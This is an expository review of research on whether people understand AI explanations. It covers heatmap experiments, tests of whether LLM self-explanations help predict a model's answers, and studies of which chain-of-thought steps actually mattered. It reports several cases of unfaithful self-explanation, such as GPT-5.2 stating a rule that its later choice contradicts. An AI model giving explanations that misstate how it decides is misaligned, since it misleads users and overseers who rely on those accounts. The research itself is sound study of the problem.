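When people lower their ratings after a test, their earlier ratings were probably too high, but the drop doesn't show who understood the model. To find that out, researchers have to compare each person's rating with what that person can do. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict an AI's decisions, describe in their own words what the AI based those decisions on, and rate the explanations. They also varied how correct the explanations were to see whether people understood less when an explanation was partly wrong.

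### Finding the peak or valley

Participants saw one curve at a time and predicted whether the AI would put it in Class A or Class B. To make each 200-point curve, the researchers started with a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a small random step at each point. They then added a peak or a valley to a randomly placed stretch of 30 points. Curves with a peak belonged to Class A, and curves with a valley belonged to Class B.

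The peak was 1 unit high and the valley 1 unit deep. The random walk alone, with steps of about 0.15, typically drifts by 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8 units over 30 points. The curves therefore had accidental peaks and valleys about as large as the one that counted, so participants needed the explanation to know where to look.

The explanation was a heatmap, laid over the curve, that supposedly marked the points most important to the AI's decision. One group saw heatmaps centred on the 30 relevant points. For the other three groups, the researchers slid the highlighted stretch left or right until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of those points. At 70%, they moved it nine points, so it covered 21 relevant points and nine irrelevant ones. The heatmaps had the same slightly noisy look in every group.

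Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's decision after each prediction. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.50. The heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test. They couldn't reveal the answer, because they showed where to look but not whether the curve had a peak or a valley there.

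### Why the researchers invented the AI

This AI was fictional, like the system that chose meals for aliens. The researchers decided each curve's class when they made the curve, then presented that class as the AI's decision. To make a heatmap that was exactly 85% correct, they had to know which points drove the decision. With a real model, they would have had to work this out, because a model can classify such curves well while relying on something other than the peak.

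Only the position of the highlighted stretch changed between groups, so the design isolates the effect of correctness, which the earlier comparisons of heatmap methods couldn't do. The abstract curves also kept participants from relying on prior knowledge.

One limitation is that the invented AI never made a mistake, so a correct heatmap showed both what the AI used and what determined the class. A real model may rely on an irrelevant pattern, such as the snow behind a wolf, and a correct heatmap then reveals bad reasoning. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. Real heatmaps can also go wrong in other ways, such as by highlighting scattered fragments, so "85% correct" in this experiment doesn't correspond to a score for a real method.

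### Accuracy by level of correctness

The table shows the results on the 20 test curves. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores varied within a group.

| Heatmap correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 |

A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small, so Baer and colleagues ran two tests for each comparison. With the first, they checked whether accuracy had fallen at all. With the second, they checked whether they could rule out a fall of 0.10 or more, which amounts to two extra mistakes in 20 curves. The two test statistics are

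t₁ = loss / standard error

t₂ = (0.10 − loss) / standard error

where the standard error is how much the loss would typically vary by chance from one sample to another. Each result is significant if it exceeds about 1.66. Between the 100% and 85% groups, the loss was 0.066 and the standard error about 0.042, so t₁ was about 1.6 and t₂ about 0.8. The researchers could neither confirm a loss nor rule out a large one.

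| Comparison | Loss | p-value for any loss | p-value for a loss below 0.10 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 0.066 | .059 | .206 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 0.146 | < .001 | .886 | Accuracy fell |
| 100% to 55% | 0.165 | < .001 | .956 | Accuracy fell |
| 85% to 70% | 0.081 | .006 | .267 | Accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | 0.019 | .232 | .001 | No fall of 0.10 or more |

Baer and colleagues call the three confirmed losses "meaningful", but their definition only requires that a loss of 0.10 remains possible. The estimated loss between 85% and 70% is smaller than 0.10. They did not correct for making five comparisons, but the three confirmed losses would remain significant even under a strict correction, which would require p-values below .01.

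The inconclusive comparison may be the most relevant in practice, because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much. They planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, but scores in the 100% group varied much more. Reliably detecting a loss of 0.066 would take roughly 125 people per group.

Baer and colleagues conclude that below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, further errors make little difference. But the comparison between the 70% and 55% groups could hardly have shown a large drop, because the 70% group's accuracy was only 0.044 above the 0.50 expected from guessing. On an easier task, accuracy might have started higher and kept falling steadily down to 55% correctness. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the worst heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right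 place.

### Who learned from a correct heatmap

Scores in the 100% group formed two clusters, one high and one near chance, so almost nobody scored close to the average of 0.690. Of the 51 people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. If those 23 averaged 0.90, the other 28 would have averaged about 0.52, little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned the pattern, rather than making everyone's predictions slightly worse.

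It is unclear why more than half of the people with correct heatmaps failed to learn. They had to discover for themselves that the shape of the curve mattered, and which shape went with which class. On average, the 100% group was detectably above chance by the seventh practice curve, so those who learned the pattern seem to have done so early. Some of the others may not have tried very hard. Baer and colleagues paid £3 for an expected 20 minutes of work, and half of the participants finished in about 12. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a check on the instructions, so the general public might do worse.

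### Predicting the class and naming the feature

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it referred to local peaks or troughs, and as incorrect if it named something else, such as the overall trend. In the 100% group, 14 of 51 people answered correctly, compared with 17 of 51 in the 85% group, 4 of 50 in the 70% group and 2 of 48 in the 55% group.

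Among people with correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 who named the right feature also predicted at least 16 curves correctly. Predicting well was a much less reliable sign that someone could name the feature. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 correctly, 12 named the right feature, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

Luck does not explain the other 11. There are 2²⁰ equally likely ways to guess on 20 curves, and 6,196 of them give 16 or more correct answers:

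(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%

If all 51 people had guessed, an average of 0.3 would have reached 16. Luck may have helped a few people who had only partly learned the pattern, since someone able to predict 70% of curves would reach 16 about a quarter of the time, but even they would have learned something they couldn't state.

The two abilities were still related. Of the 28 people who scored below 16, only two (7%) named the right feature, compared with 52% of the good predictors. Naming the right feature was therefore fairly good evidence that someone could predict the AI, but failing to name it was only weak evidence that they couldn't.

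In the 85% group, even a correct statement was less informative, because only 8 of the 17 people who named the right feature reached 16. The other nine may have known what to look for but sometimes judged the wrong part of the curve because the heatmap was slightly misplaced. These numbers are small, and Baer and colleagues note that a brief mention of "peaks" counted as correct even if the person understood the rule only vaguely.

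### Why good predictors named the wrong feature

People may have had a skill they couldn't put into words. Explaining a system requires people to articulate what they know about it, as Speith and colleagues note, but predicting its output may not. A participant might have learned to associate certain shapes under the heatmap with Class A without ever forming a sentence about them.

Psychologists had seen a similar gap long before. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes a 1988 experiment by Hayes and Broadbent in which people tried to make a simulated person on a computer friendly. On each turn, they entered an attitude, such as "polite", and the computer replied with an attitude calculated from theirs by a simple formula with a small random element. When the formula used the attitude they had just entered, people learned the task and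 could describe it very accurately. When it used their attitude from the turn before, they also learned the task, but their descriptions were very poor.

Psychologists have long disputed whether such results reveal unconscious knowledge of a rule. Shanks and St. John reviewed experiments on learning without awareness and concluded that none had established it satisfactorily. They argue that people who can't report a rule have often memorised examples, or fragments of examples, instead. A participant in the curve experiment might remember a few highlighted humps that turned out to be Class A, and compare each new curve with them. If the researchers then asked her for the AI's pattern, she would have to make up a general rule. She could therefore predict well and state a wrong rule without having unconsciously learned the correct one.

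Shanks and St. John also question whether tests of awareness are sensitive enough to detect everything a person consciously knows. A single open question after 40 curves probably isn't sensitive enough. According to *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, a study of how people learn tone patterns in speech, verbal reports can miss knowledge that people are unsure of or have since forgotten. A participant who half suspected that peaks mattered might have written down something else.

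The gap could also come from how the researchers coded short answers. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract pattern in a curve is hard to describe. Someone who noticed the peaks but wrote that the line "goes up" in the coloured part might have received no credit, because the coding treated trend as a wrong feature. If all nine wrong answers from good predictors were clumsy descriptions of the right feature, 21 of the 23 would have known it. It is unlikely that all nine were, but the experiment can't rule out that many of them were. Asking people to choose the Class A shape from several drawings would have tested their knowledge without requiring them to describe it.

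Baer and colleagues suggest that some people learned how to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of the AI. Across all four groups, 23 people, six of them in the 100% group, described only the heatmap or the highlighted regions and did not mention the curve. In such a simple task, it is hard to distinguish learning to use the heatmap from understanding the AI, because knowing which shape under the heatmap goes with which class is nearly the whole rule. Removing the heatmap during the test would not help, because the task was designed so that even someone who knew the rule perfectly would struggle without it to tell the important peak from the accidental ones.

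### How the ratings compared

Participants also rated five statements, adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from 1 to 5. With correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups had predicted the test curves little better than chance. They had also seen the AI's decision after each of 20 practice curves, and their accuracy stayed near chance throughout the practice. Chromik and colleagues found that people lowered their ratings when they saw their test results, but more than a third of the participants in these two groups said that they understood the AI despite the discouraging feedback.

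These percentages correspond to about 30, 20 and 18 people. In the same groups, 14, 4 and 2 people named the right feature. Even if all of those who named it also agreed that they understood the AI, at least 16 other people in each group claimed to understand it but did not name the right feature.

The ratings were somewhat sensitive to correctness. Agreement fell by about a third between the 100% group and the two worst groups, while accuracy above chance fell by more than three-quarters, from 0.190 to 0.044 and 0.025. Participants were also more critical of some qualities than others. Even with correct heatmaps, fewer than 35% agreed that the explanations seemed complete, which was fair because the heatmaps didn't show which shape belonged to which class.

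Baer and colleagues then compared ratings with accuracy person by person. Averaged across the four groups, the correlations among the five ratings were strong, at 0.65 to 0.83, but their correlations with accuracy were no higher than 0.24. As in earlier studies, people seem to have formed a general opinion of the explanations that had little to do with how well they could predict the AI. But the correlations with accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with correct heatmaps and mostly near zero in the others.

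Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings reflected accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. For the two worst groups, a simpler reason is that there was hardly any difference in ability for the ratings to reflect. People who guess on 20 curves don't all score exactly 10. Their accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.112

The actual standard deviations were 0.131 at 70% and 0.125 at 55%. Measured by variance, the square of the standard deviation, guessing alone would produce about three-quarters of the variation in the first group and four-fifths in the second. No rating can predict who will guess well, so the low correlations in these groups are weak evidence about people's self-knowledge. The 40% and 37% who said they understood are much better evidence that people overestimated themselves.

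This reasoning doesn't explain the near-zero correlations in the 85% group, whose scores varied much more than guessing would produce. Slightly wrong heatmaps may have left people in that group unable to tell whether they had learned the pattern. But with 51 people, a correlation can easily be off by 0.28 in either direction, so the true correlations for the 85% and 100% groups could be similar.

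The researchers also split the 100% group at 16 correct answers. Among the 23 people who scored 16 or more, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.21 to 0.33. Among the 28 who scored lower, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be least informative about the people who most need help. The same objection applies, because many of the 28 were probably guessing. Ratings can identify people who need help if those who failed to learn gave lower ratings than those who succeeded. The correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 across the whole group suggest that they did, to some extent.

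Baer and colleagues preregistered the accuracy comparisons, but all of their analyses of ratings were exploratory. They advise caution about the split because the subgroups were small and were defined by the same score being predicted.

The ratings also don't show whether the good predictors' knowledge was unconscious. As the study of tone patterns describes, psychologists sometimes treat knowledge as unconscious if people's confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. The correlations of 0.21 to 0.33 would be evidence against unconscious knowledge, but with 23 people they can't be distinguished from zero. The participants also rated the explanations as a whole, not how sure they were of each prediction. If they had rated their confidence for every test curve, the researchers would have had 20 pairs of confidence and accuracy for each person instead of one.

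## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

In the curve experiment, people had to discover the AI's rule themselves, but a language model can state a rule in a self-explanation given with its answer. That explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. If it does reflect how the model decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to related questions. Researchers test this with counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal did for other kinds of explanation.

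### From dolphins to starfish

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give an example in which a user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user should then expect the model to say yes when she asks whether starfish swim. If it says no, it is right about starfish, but its explanation has given her a false mental model.

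The test itself comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. It works as follows:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes ten follow-up questions that the explanation should help with.
3. People infer the model's answer to each follow-up from the explanation, and set aside any question that the explanation doesn't settle.
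4. The model answers the follow-ups, and the researchers compare its answers with what people inferred.

The main score is called precision, though it differs from the precision of a rule in a loan explanation:

precision = follow-ups where the inference matches the model's answer / follow-ups that the explanation settles

If people can use the explanation about aquatic animals to predict the model's answers to eight follow-up questions, and the model answers six of them as predicted, the explanation's precision is 75%. An explanation could score well even if it let people predict very little, so the researchers also measure how varied those questions are.

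People often disagree about whether an explanation is enough to predict a model's other answers. One model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human gave the average lifespan of each. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model seemed to compare lifespans. Others objected that the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether an answer follows logically from the explanation, using common sense to fill any gaps. Annotators still agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50.

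The results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the 2023 version of the paper, precision on general-knowledge questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

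These percentages don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did as well on the follow-ups, someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the correct answer would have been right about 76% of the time, close to the average precision of 80%. Bad explanations do lower precision, which fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

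Annotators also rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), although different annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

Longer outputs need a different score, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit and colleagues checked whether the points named in GPT-4 Turbo's explanation reappeared in its next output. About 81% to 89% of the points did for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for medical advice. The result for summaries may be less impressive than it looks, because one of the model's explanations was that a summary should include the key event, which most summaries would do anyway.

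### Twenty-eight volunteers and a robot

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth added the missing "before" score by testing people's predictions without the model's explanation first. Their participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. In the first phase, participants saw a question, the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4), and a follow-up question. They guessed how the robot would answer the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

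Each of the 50 starting questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of the seven follow-ups freely. The other four changed the starting question in a set way, such as by turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Each row of the table except the last covers 100 answers per phase.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change in points |
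|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Background fact added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Quantity or degree changed | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

With explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, where 3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 meant "confident", but they got over a third of their answers wrong.

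Accuracy depended far more on the type of question than on the explanation. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss. In one example, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up was whether they could if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. Most readers would probably expect GPT-4 to say yes to such questions, but the low scores suggest that it often didn't answer them as expected.

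Hong and Roth found four patterns in the reasons people wrote:

- Some explanations stated a criterion that applied to the follow-up too. One participant read that free or cheap school lunches go to eligible students, and inferred that few students are guaranteed lunch.
- Some follow-ups hardly differed from the first question, so people were already right and the explanation added nothing.
- Some follow-ups changed a condition that the explanation didn't address. One participant wasn't sure whether the robot would still think that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800.
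- Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and led people to abandon a correct prediction. An explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the robot would call police officers' work dangerous.

The paper doesn't report how often each pattern occurred. The instructions also encouraged participants to quote the explanation, so people who didn't rely on it may have written as if they did.

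### Could the gain be chance?

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's ability to anticipate the model, but they give no margin of error for the two-point gain. A rough one is easy to calculate. With 700 answers per phase, and treating every answer as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

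The answers were not really independent, though. The instructions for the second phase thank people for "continuing" and promise the same starting questions, so the same people apparently answered the same questions twice. This can make a small gain more reliable, because hard questions are equally hard both times. The rows of the table add up to 430 correct answers before and 445 after, a net gain of 15. In the usual test for such pairs,

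z = net gain / √(answers that switched between right and wrong)

and the result is significant if z is at least 1.96. The gain of 15 would therefore pass if no more than 58 of the 700 answers had switched in either direction. The paper doesn't give the number of switches. Even that test would treat each person's answers as separate evidence, although 28 people gave about 25 answers each per phase and one person's habits could affect many of them.

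As in Hase and Bansal's test, nobody went through both phases without explanations, so seeing the questions a second time could have improved people's guesses or raised their confidence. The guidelines may also have made people more confident, because they described the explanation as covering the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", when it was about the first question. Someone who believed the guidelines had good reason to be confident and could have copied the answer at the end of the explanation.

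The rise in confidence is much too large to be chance, whatever caused it. The evidence that people predicted GPT-4 better is weak, but the study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. The study therefore supports the conclusion that these volunteers felt much surer of their predictions without becoming clearly better at them, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion.

### Software trained to take the test

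A larger study would need more volunteers, so researchers have tried to replace them with software. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed SimEvals, in which a machine learning model takes the test. The researchers train the model on the information participants would see and the right answers, then test it on new cases. If the model can't learn to answer the questions, the explanation probably lacks the information people would need.

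The researchers compared the software with people on three tasks. The first was Hase and Bansal's income prediction test. In the second, participants judged whether increasing one input would increase the model's output. The third used the fault that Kaur and colleagues had planted by changing the age of some high earners to 38. For the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 online workers per condition.

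| Task | What they saw | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Predict the output | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| Predict the output | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Judge the effect of raising a fact | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| Judge the effect of raising a fact | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| Judge the effect of raising a fact | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect the altered ages | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
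| Detect the altered ages | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Detect the altered ages | Model outputs only | 67% | 41% |

The explanation that helped the software most in each task also helped people most. But the software scored far higher than people did, so its scores can't predict how well people will do. Small differences in the software's scores also didn't appear in people's scores. SHAP gave the software a slight advantage in the second task, but people with SHAP did no better than people without any explanation.

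Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend the method to inform human studies, not replace them. It can save participants' time by eliminating explanations that contain too little information, but an explanation that passes may still confuse people. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), also calls replacement unrealistic for now, because this kind of software doesn't share people's cognitive biases. In a later check, reported in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), the software generally agreed with a study of fraud detection that had found no difference between three explanation methods. This adds little support for the method, because the study had limited statistical power and might have missed a real difference.

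### Language models as the participants

Language models can take these tests without special training because they can read the instructions and explanations. In the experiments by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.50). But the annotators had to apply a common rule about what follows from an explanation, which is easier to copy than the way students guess.

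Hong and Roth's language-model judges often made different predictions from people. On the questions that both answered, the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made the same prediction as the person about 60% of the time in the first phase and 59% in the second. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with people only about 57% of the time in each phase, based on the paper's breakdown by question type. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time. The paper doesn't report how often people agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between participants.

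Explanations also seemed to help the judges much more than they helped people, by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. Most of this difference may come from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. When GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, it declined to answer about 36% of the questions before seeing the explanations and 19% after. Its overall accuracy rose by 16 points, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 86%, which is about the same as the gain among people.

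Several studies from 2026 use language models as the only predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report the most encouraging results. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real records, such as two patients who differ in at most two facts, which avoids the strange edits of earlier tests. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The main score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

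normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalised gain is 9 / 30, or 30%. Every model's explanations increased accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%.

Some explanations were badly wrong. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

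An explanation can also help predict a model's behaviour without revealing anything special about that model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Normalised gains fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. If so, this knowledge accounts for only about a tenth of the benefit, and most of the rest comes from reasons any capable model might give.

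Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar result with smaller models that answered questions about a passage. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised a judge's rate of exactly correct predictions by 24 points for Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18 points for other models' answers. Explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. Their earlier study had found no clear difference between the two kinds of explanation, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may depend on the task.

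*Would This Change Your Answer?*, published by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in August 2026, reported less encouraging results from realistic conversations. The researchers looked for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the output of a short piece of code. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30.

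They then asked two other models to explain such behaviour of their own, and had five language models of different strengths predict whether particular edits would change it. The explanations did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the two models on the findings of earlier investigations, their explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and many were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because classifying tidy records is a different task from explaining unusual mistakes.

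If the same explanation can help one language model and mislead another, it's hard to infer from either result how it would affect people. The August experiment included no human predictors, so it can't show whether readers would benefit like the weaker models or be misled like the stronger ones.

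## Finding which reasoning steps mattered

People can predict a model's next answer without knowing how it reached its last one. The reasoning text a model writes step by step before its answer seems to show how it got there. Readers see a restated problem, a sum and a doubt about the result, and form an idea of which sentence led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether such ideas are right by asking people which earlier sentence a later one depended on. The average participant did little better than guessing.

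### Removing one sentence

Levy and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. To find out whether a later step depends on an earlier one, they delete the earlier step, keep everything else, and have the model write the later step again. If the new version means something different, the later step depended on the deleted one. In symbols:

c → t if and only if M(q, S) ≉ M(q, S without c)

Here t is the later step, c is the earlier one, q is the problem, and S is all the steps before t. M(q, S) is the next step the model writes after q and S, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". At least one other step must come between c and t, because if the researchers deleted the step just before t, the model would write the deleted step again.

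Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a step could change even if nothing was missing. Levy and colleagues prevented this by having the model always choose the most likely word. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new steps were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the rest.

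### The sprint question

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. After six steps, it writes the target step, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier steps the model needed in order to write this:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of all the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres
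- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark about understanding the components first.

The right answer is C, although B looks right because it is the only option that mentions the 60 metres. Without B, the model could still write a step with the same meaning as the target, and did, because the problem itself gives the length of a sprint. Without C, it wrote a step that began "So first, maybe I should find". Participants saw this new opening as a hint.

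The test had 50 such questions, each with four options and one right answer. The questions came from reasoning texts that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while solving 15 school mathematics problems. The models solved every problem correctly. All 80 participants had English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree. They could earn up to £5 extra for a high score and spent an average of 52 seconds on each question.

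### Scores close to chance

Participants got 29.0% of the questions right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, a difference of two questions out of 50. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science or technology, experience with AI, and time spent per question made no significant difference.

How well participants expected to do was also unrelated to their scores (a correlation of −0.09). Luck could account for about half of the variation in scores, which would weaken any correlation, but a strong link between expectation and ability should still have been visible.

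People did much better with DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than with Qwen3's (20.9%). A score below chance might suggest that Qwen3's texts actively misled them, but this is uncertain. The averages imply that about 26 questions came from Qwen3, and because people tended to choose the same options, a few unlucky questions could lower everyone's score at once. Suppose that half of the participants pick the same option on each question and the rest divide evenly among the other three. If the right answers were assigned at random, the average score over 26 questions would have a standard deviation of

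√((0.5² + 3 × 0.167²) / 4 − 0.25²) / √26 ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. Qwen3's result is 4.1 points below 25%, and a gap that large in either direction would occur about one time in seven. DeepSeek-R1's result is 12.8 points above 25%, which is far too much for luck. Participants could therefore see some of the dependencies in DeepSeek-R1's texts, but there is no sign that they could see any in Qwen3's.

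On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. The body of the paper's August 2025 version reports that this majority answer was correct on 40% of them, or ten questions. The abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of questions out of 25 produces that figure, so 40% is more likely to be right. The majority was more accurate than the average individual, but it was still wrong on the other 15 questions.

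### The case that readers misjudge the model

Levy and colleagues conclude that people interpret reasoning text very differently from how models use it. Participants agreed with each other too often to have been just guessing. They shared an idea of how the steps fitted together, but it usually differed from the answer key.

Some of these errors look like real misjudgements. In a problem about sheep in three cities, Qwen3 wrote that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston must have 4 times 20. Most participants thought this depended on an early step stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so the early step wasn't needed. A careful reader could have worked out that the right answer was the step "Seattle has 20 sheep".

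Independent evidence also shows that planning remarks like the one in the sprint problem can matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model's solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations and compared the final answers with those the model reached when a sentence with a different meaning took its place. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answers more than sentences that did calculations, so a reader who looks only for calculations would miss the more influential sentences.

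*State over Tokens* (2025), by the same three researchers and a fourth, explains this by proposing that reasoning text stores what the model needs for its next computation and is not a record of its earlier ones. Most of the computation need not appear in the text, so reading the text as a story of that computation can be misleading.

Important steps may also be hard to recognise from the text alone. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) counted a step as important if the reasoning model could not reach the correct answer without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the text, correctly distinguished important steps from removable ones at most 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Small classifiers trained on the reasoning model's internal activity were right at least 80% of the time.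 The experiment did not include human readers, who might do better or worse than Gemini.

### The case that the answer key is at fault

Another question supports the opposite view. A customer buys 16 glasses, with a discount on every second one. DeepSeek-R1 works out a total of $64, and the target step is "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this step depended on the one that calculated the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went on to state the total instead of checking it. A sensible account of how the model solved the problem would not mention this remark, so overlooking it does not mean that a reader has misunderstood the solution.

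The model may have been almost equally likely to check its answer or to state it. Suppose it would check in 52 of 100 continuations with the opening remark and in 48 without it. If the model always picks the most likely word, this small shift can lead to a completely different sentence.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue for similar reasons in *Thought Branches* that a single continuation isn't enough to show what caused what. They add that artificial edits can distort a sentence's influence, and that models often reintroduce deleted content later. In the sprint problem, the replacement step also starts to make a plan. Levy and colleagues compared only the first new sentence, and the model may well have mentioned the 60 metres in the next one. A changed sentence also may not change the answer, since von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions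 on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that reasoning models generally recover from disruptions to their text.

The problems were also so easy that few steps may have mattered to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) generated 50 continuations after each step to see how much it changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. Solutions to school problems from the collection Levy and colleagues used were less likely than solutions to competition problems to contain a step that changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. If no step affects the answer, a question about which step mattered is mostly about how the model worded and ordered its solution.

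Researchers don't agree on how to measure dependence either. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much each sentence affected later ones, both by resampling the text and by blocking the model's attention to a sentence. The two sets of results had an average correlation of only 0.20. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to pick the key step in reasoning by GPT-5. They did not mark the choices right or wrong, because correct dependencies are hard to define unambiguously. They reported only how much people agreed with each other, and agreement was low (between 0.11 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement).

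The 2025 test therefore shows that people are bad at predicting what a single deletion will do. It can't show how badly they misread the reasoning itself, because some correct answers depend on the reasoning's content, as in the sheep problem, while others may depend on accidents of wording, as in the glasses problem.

### An experiment to separate the two

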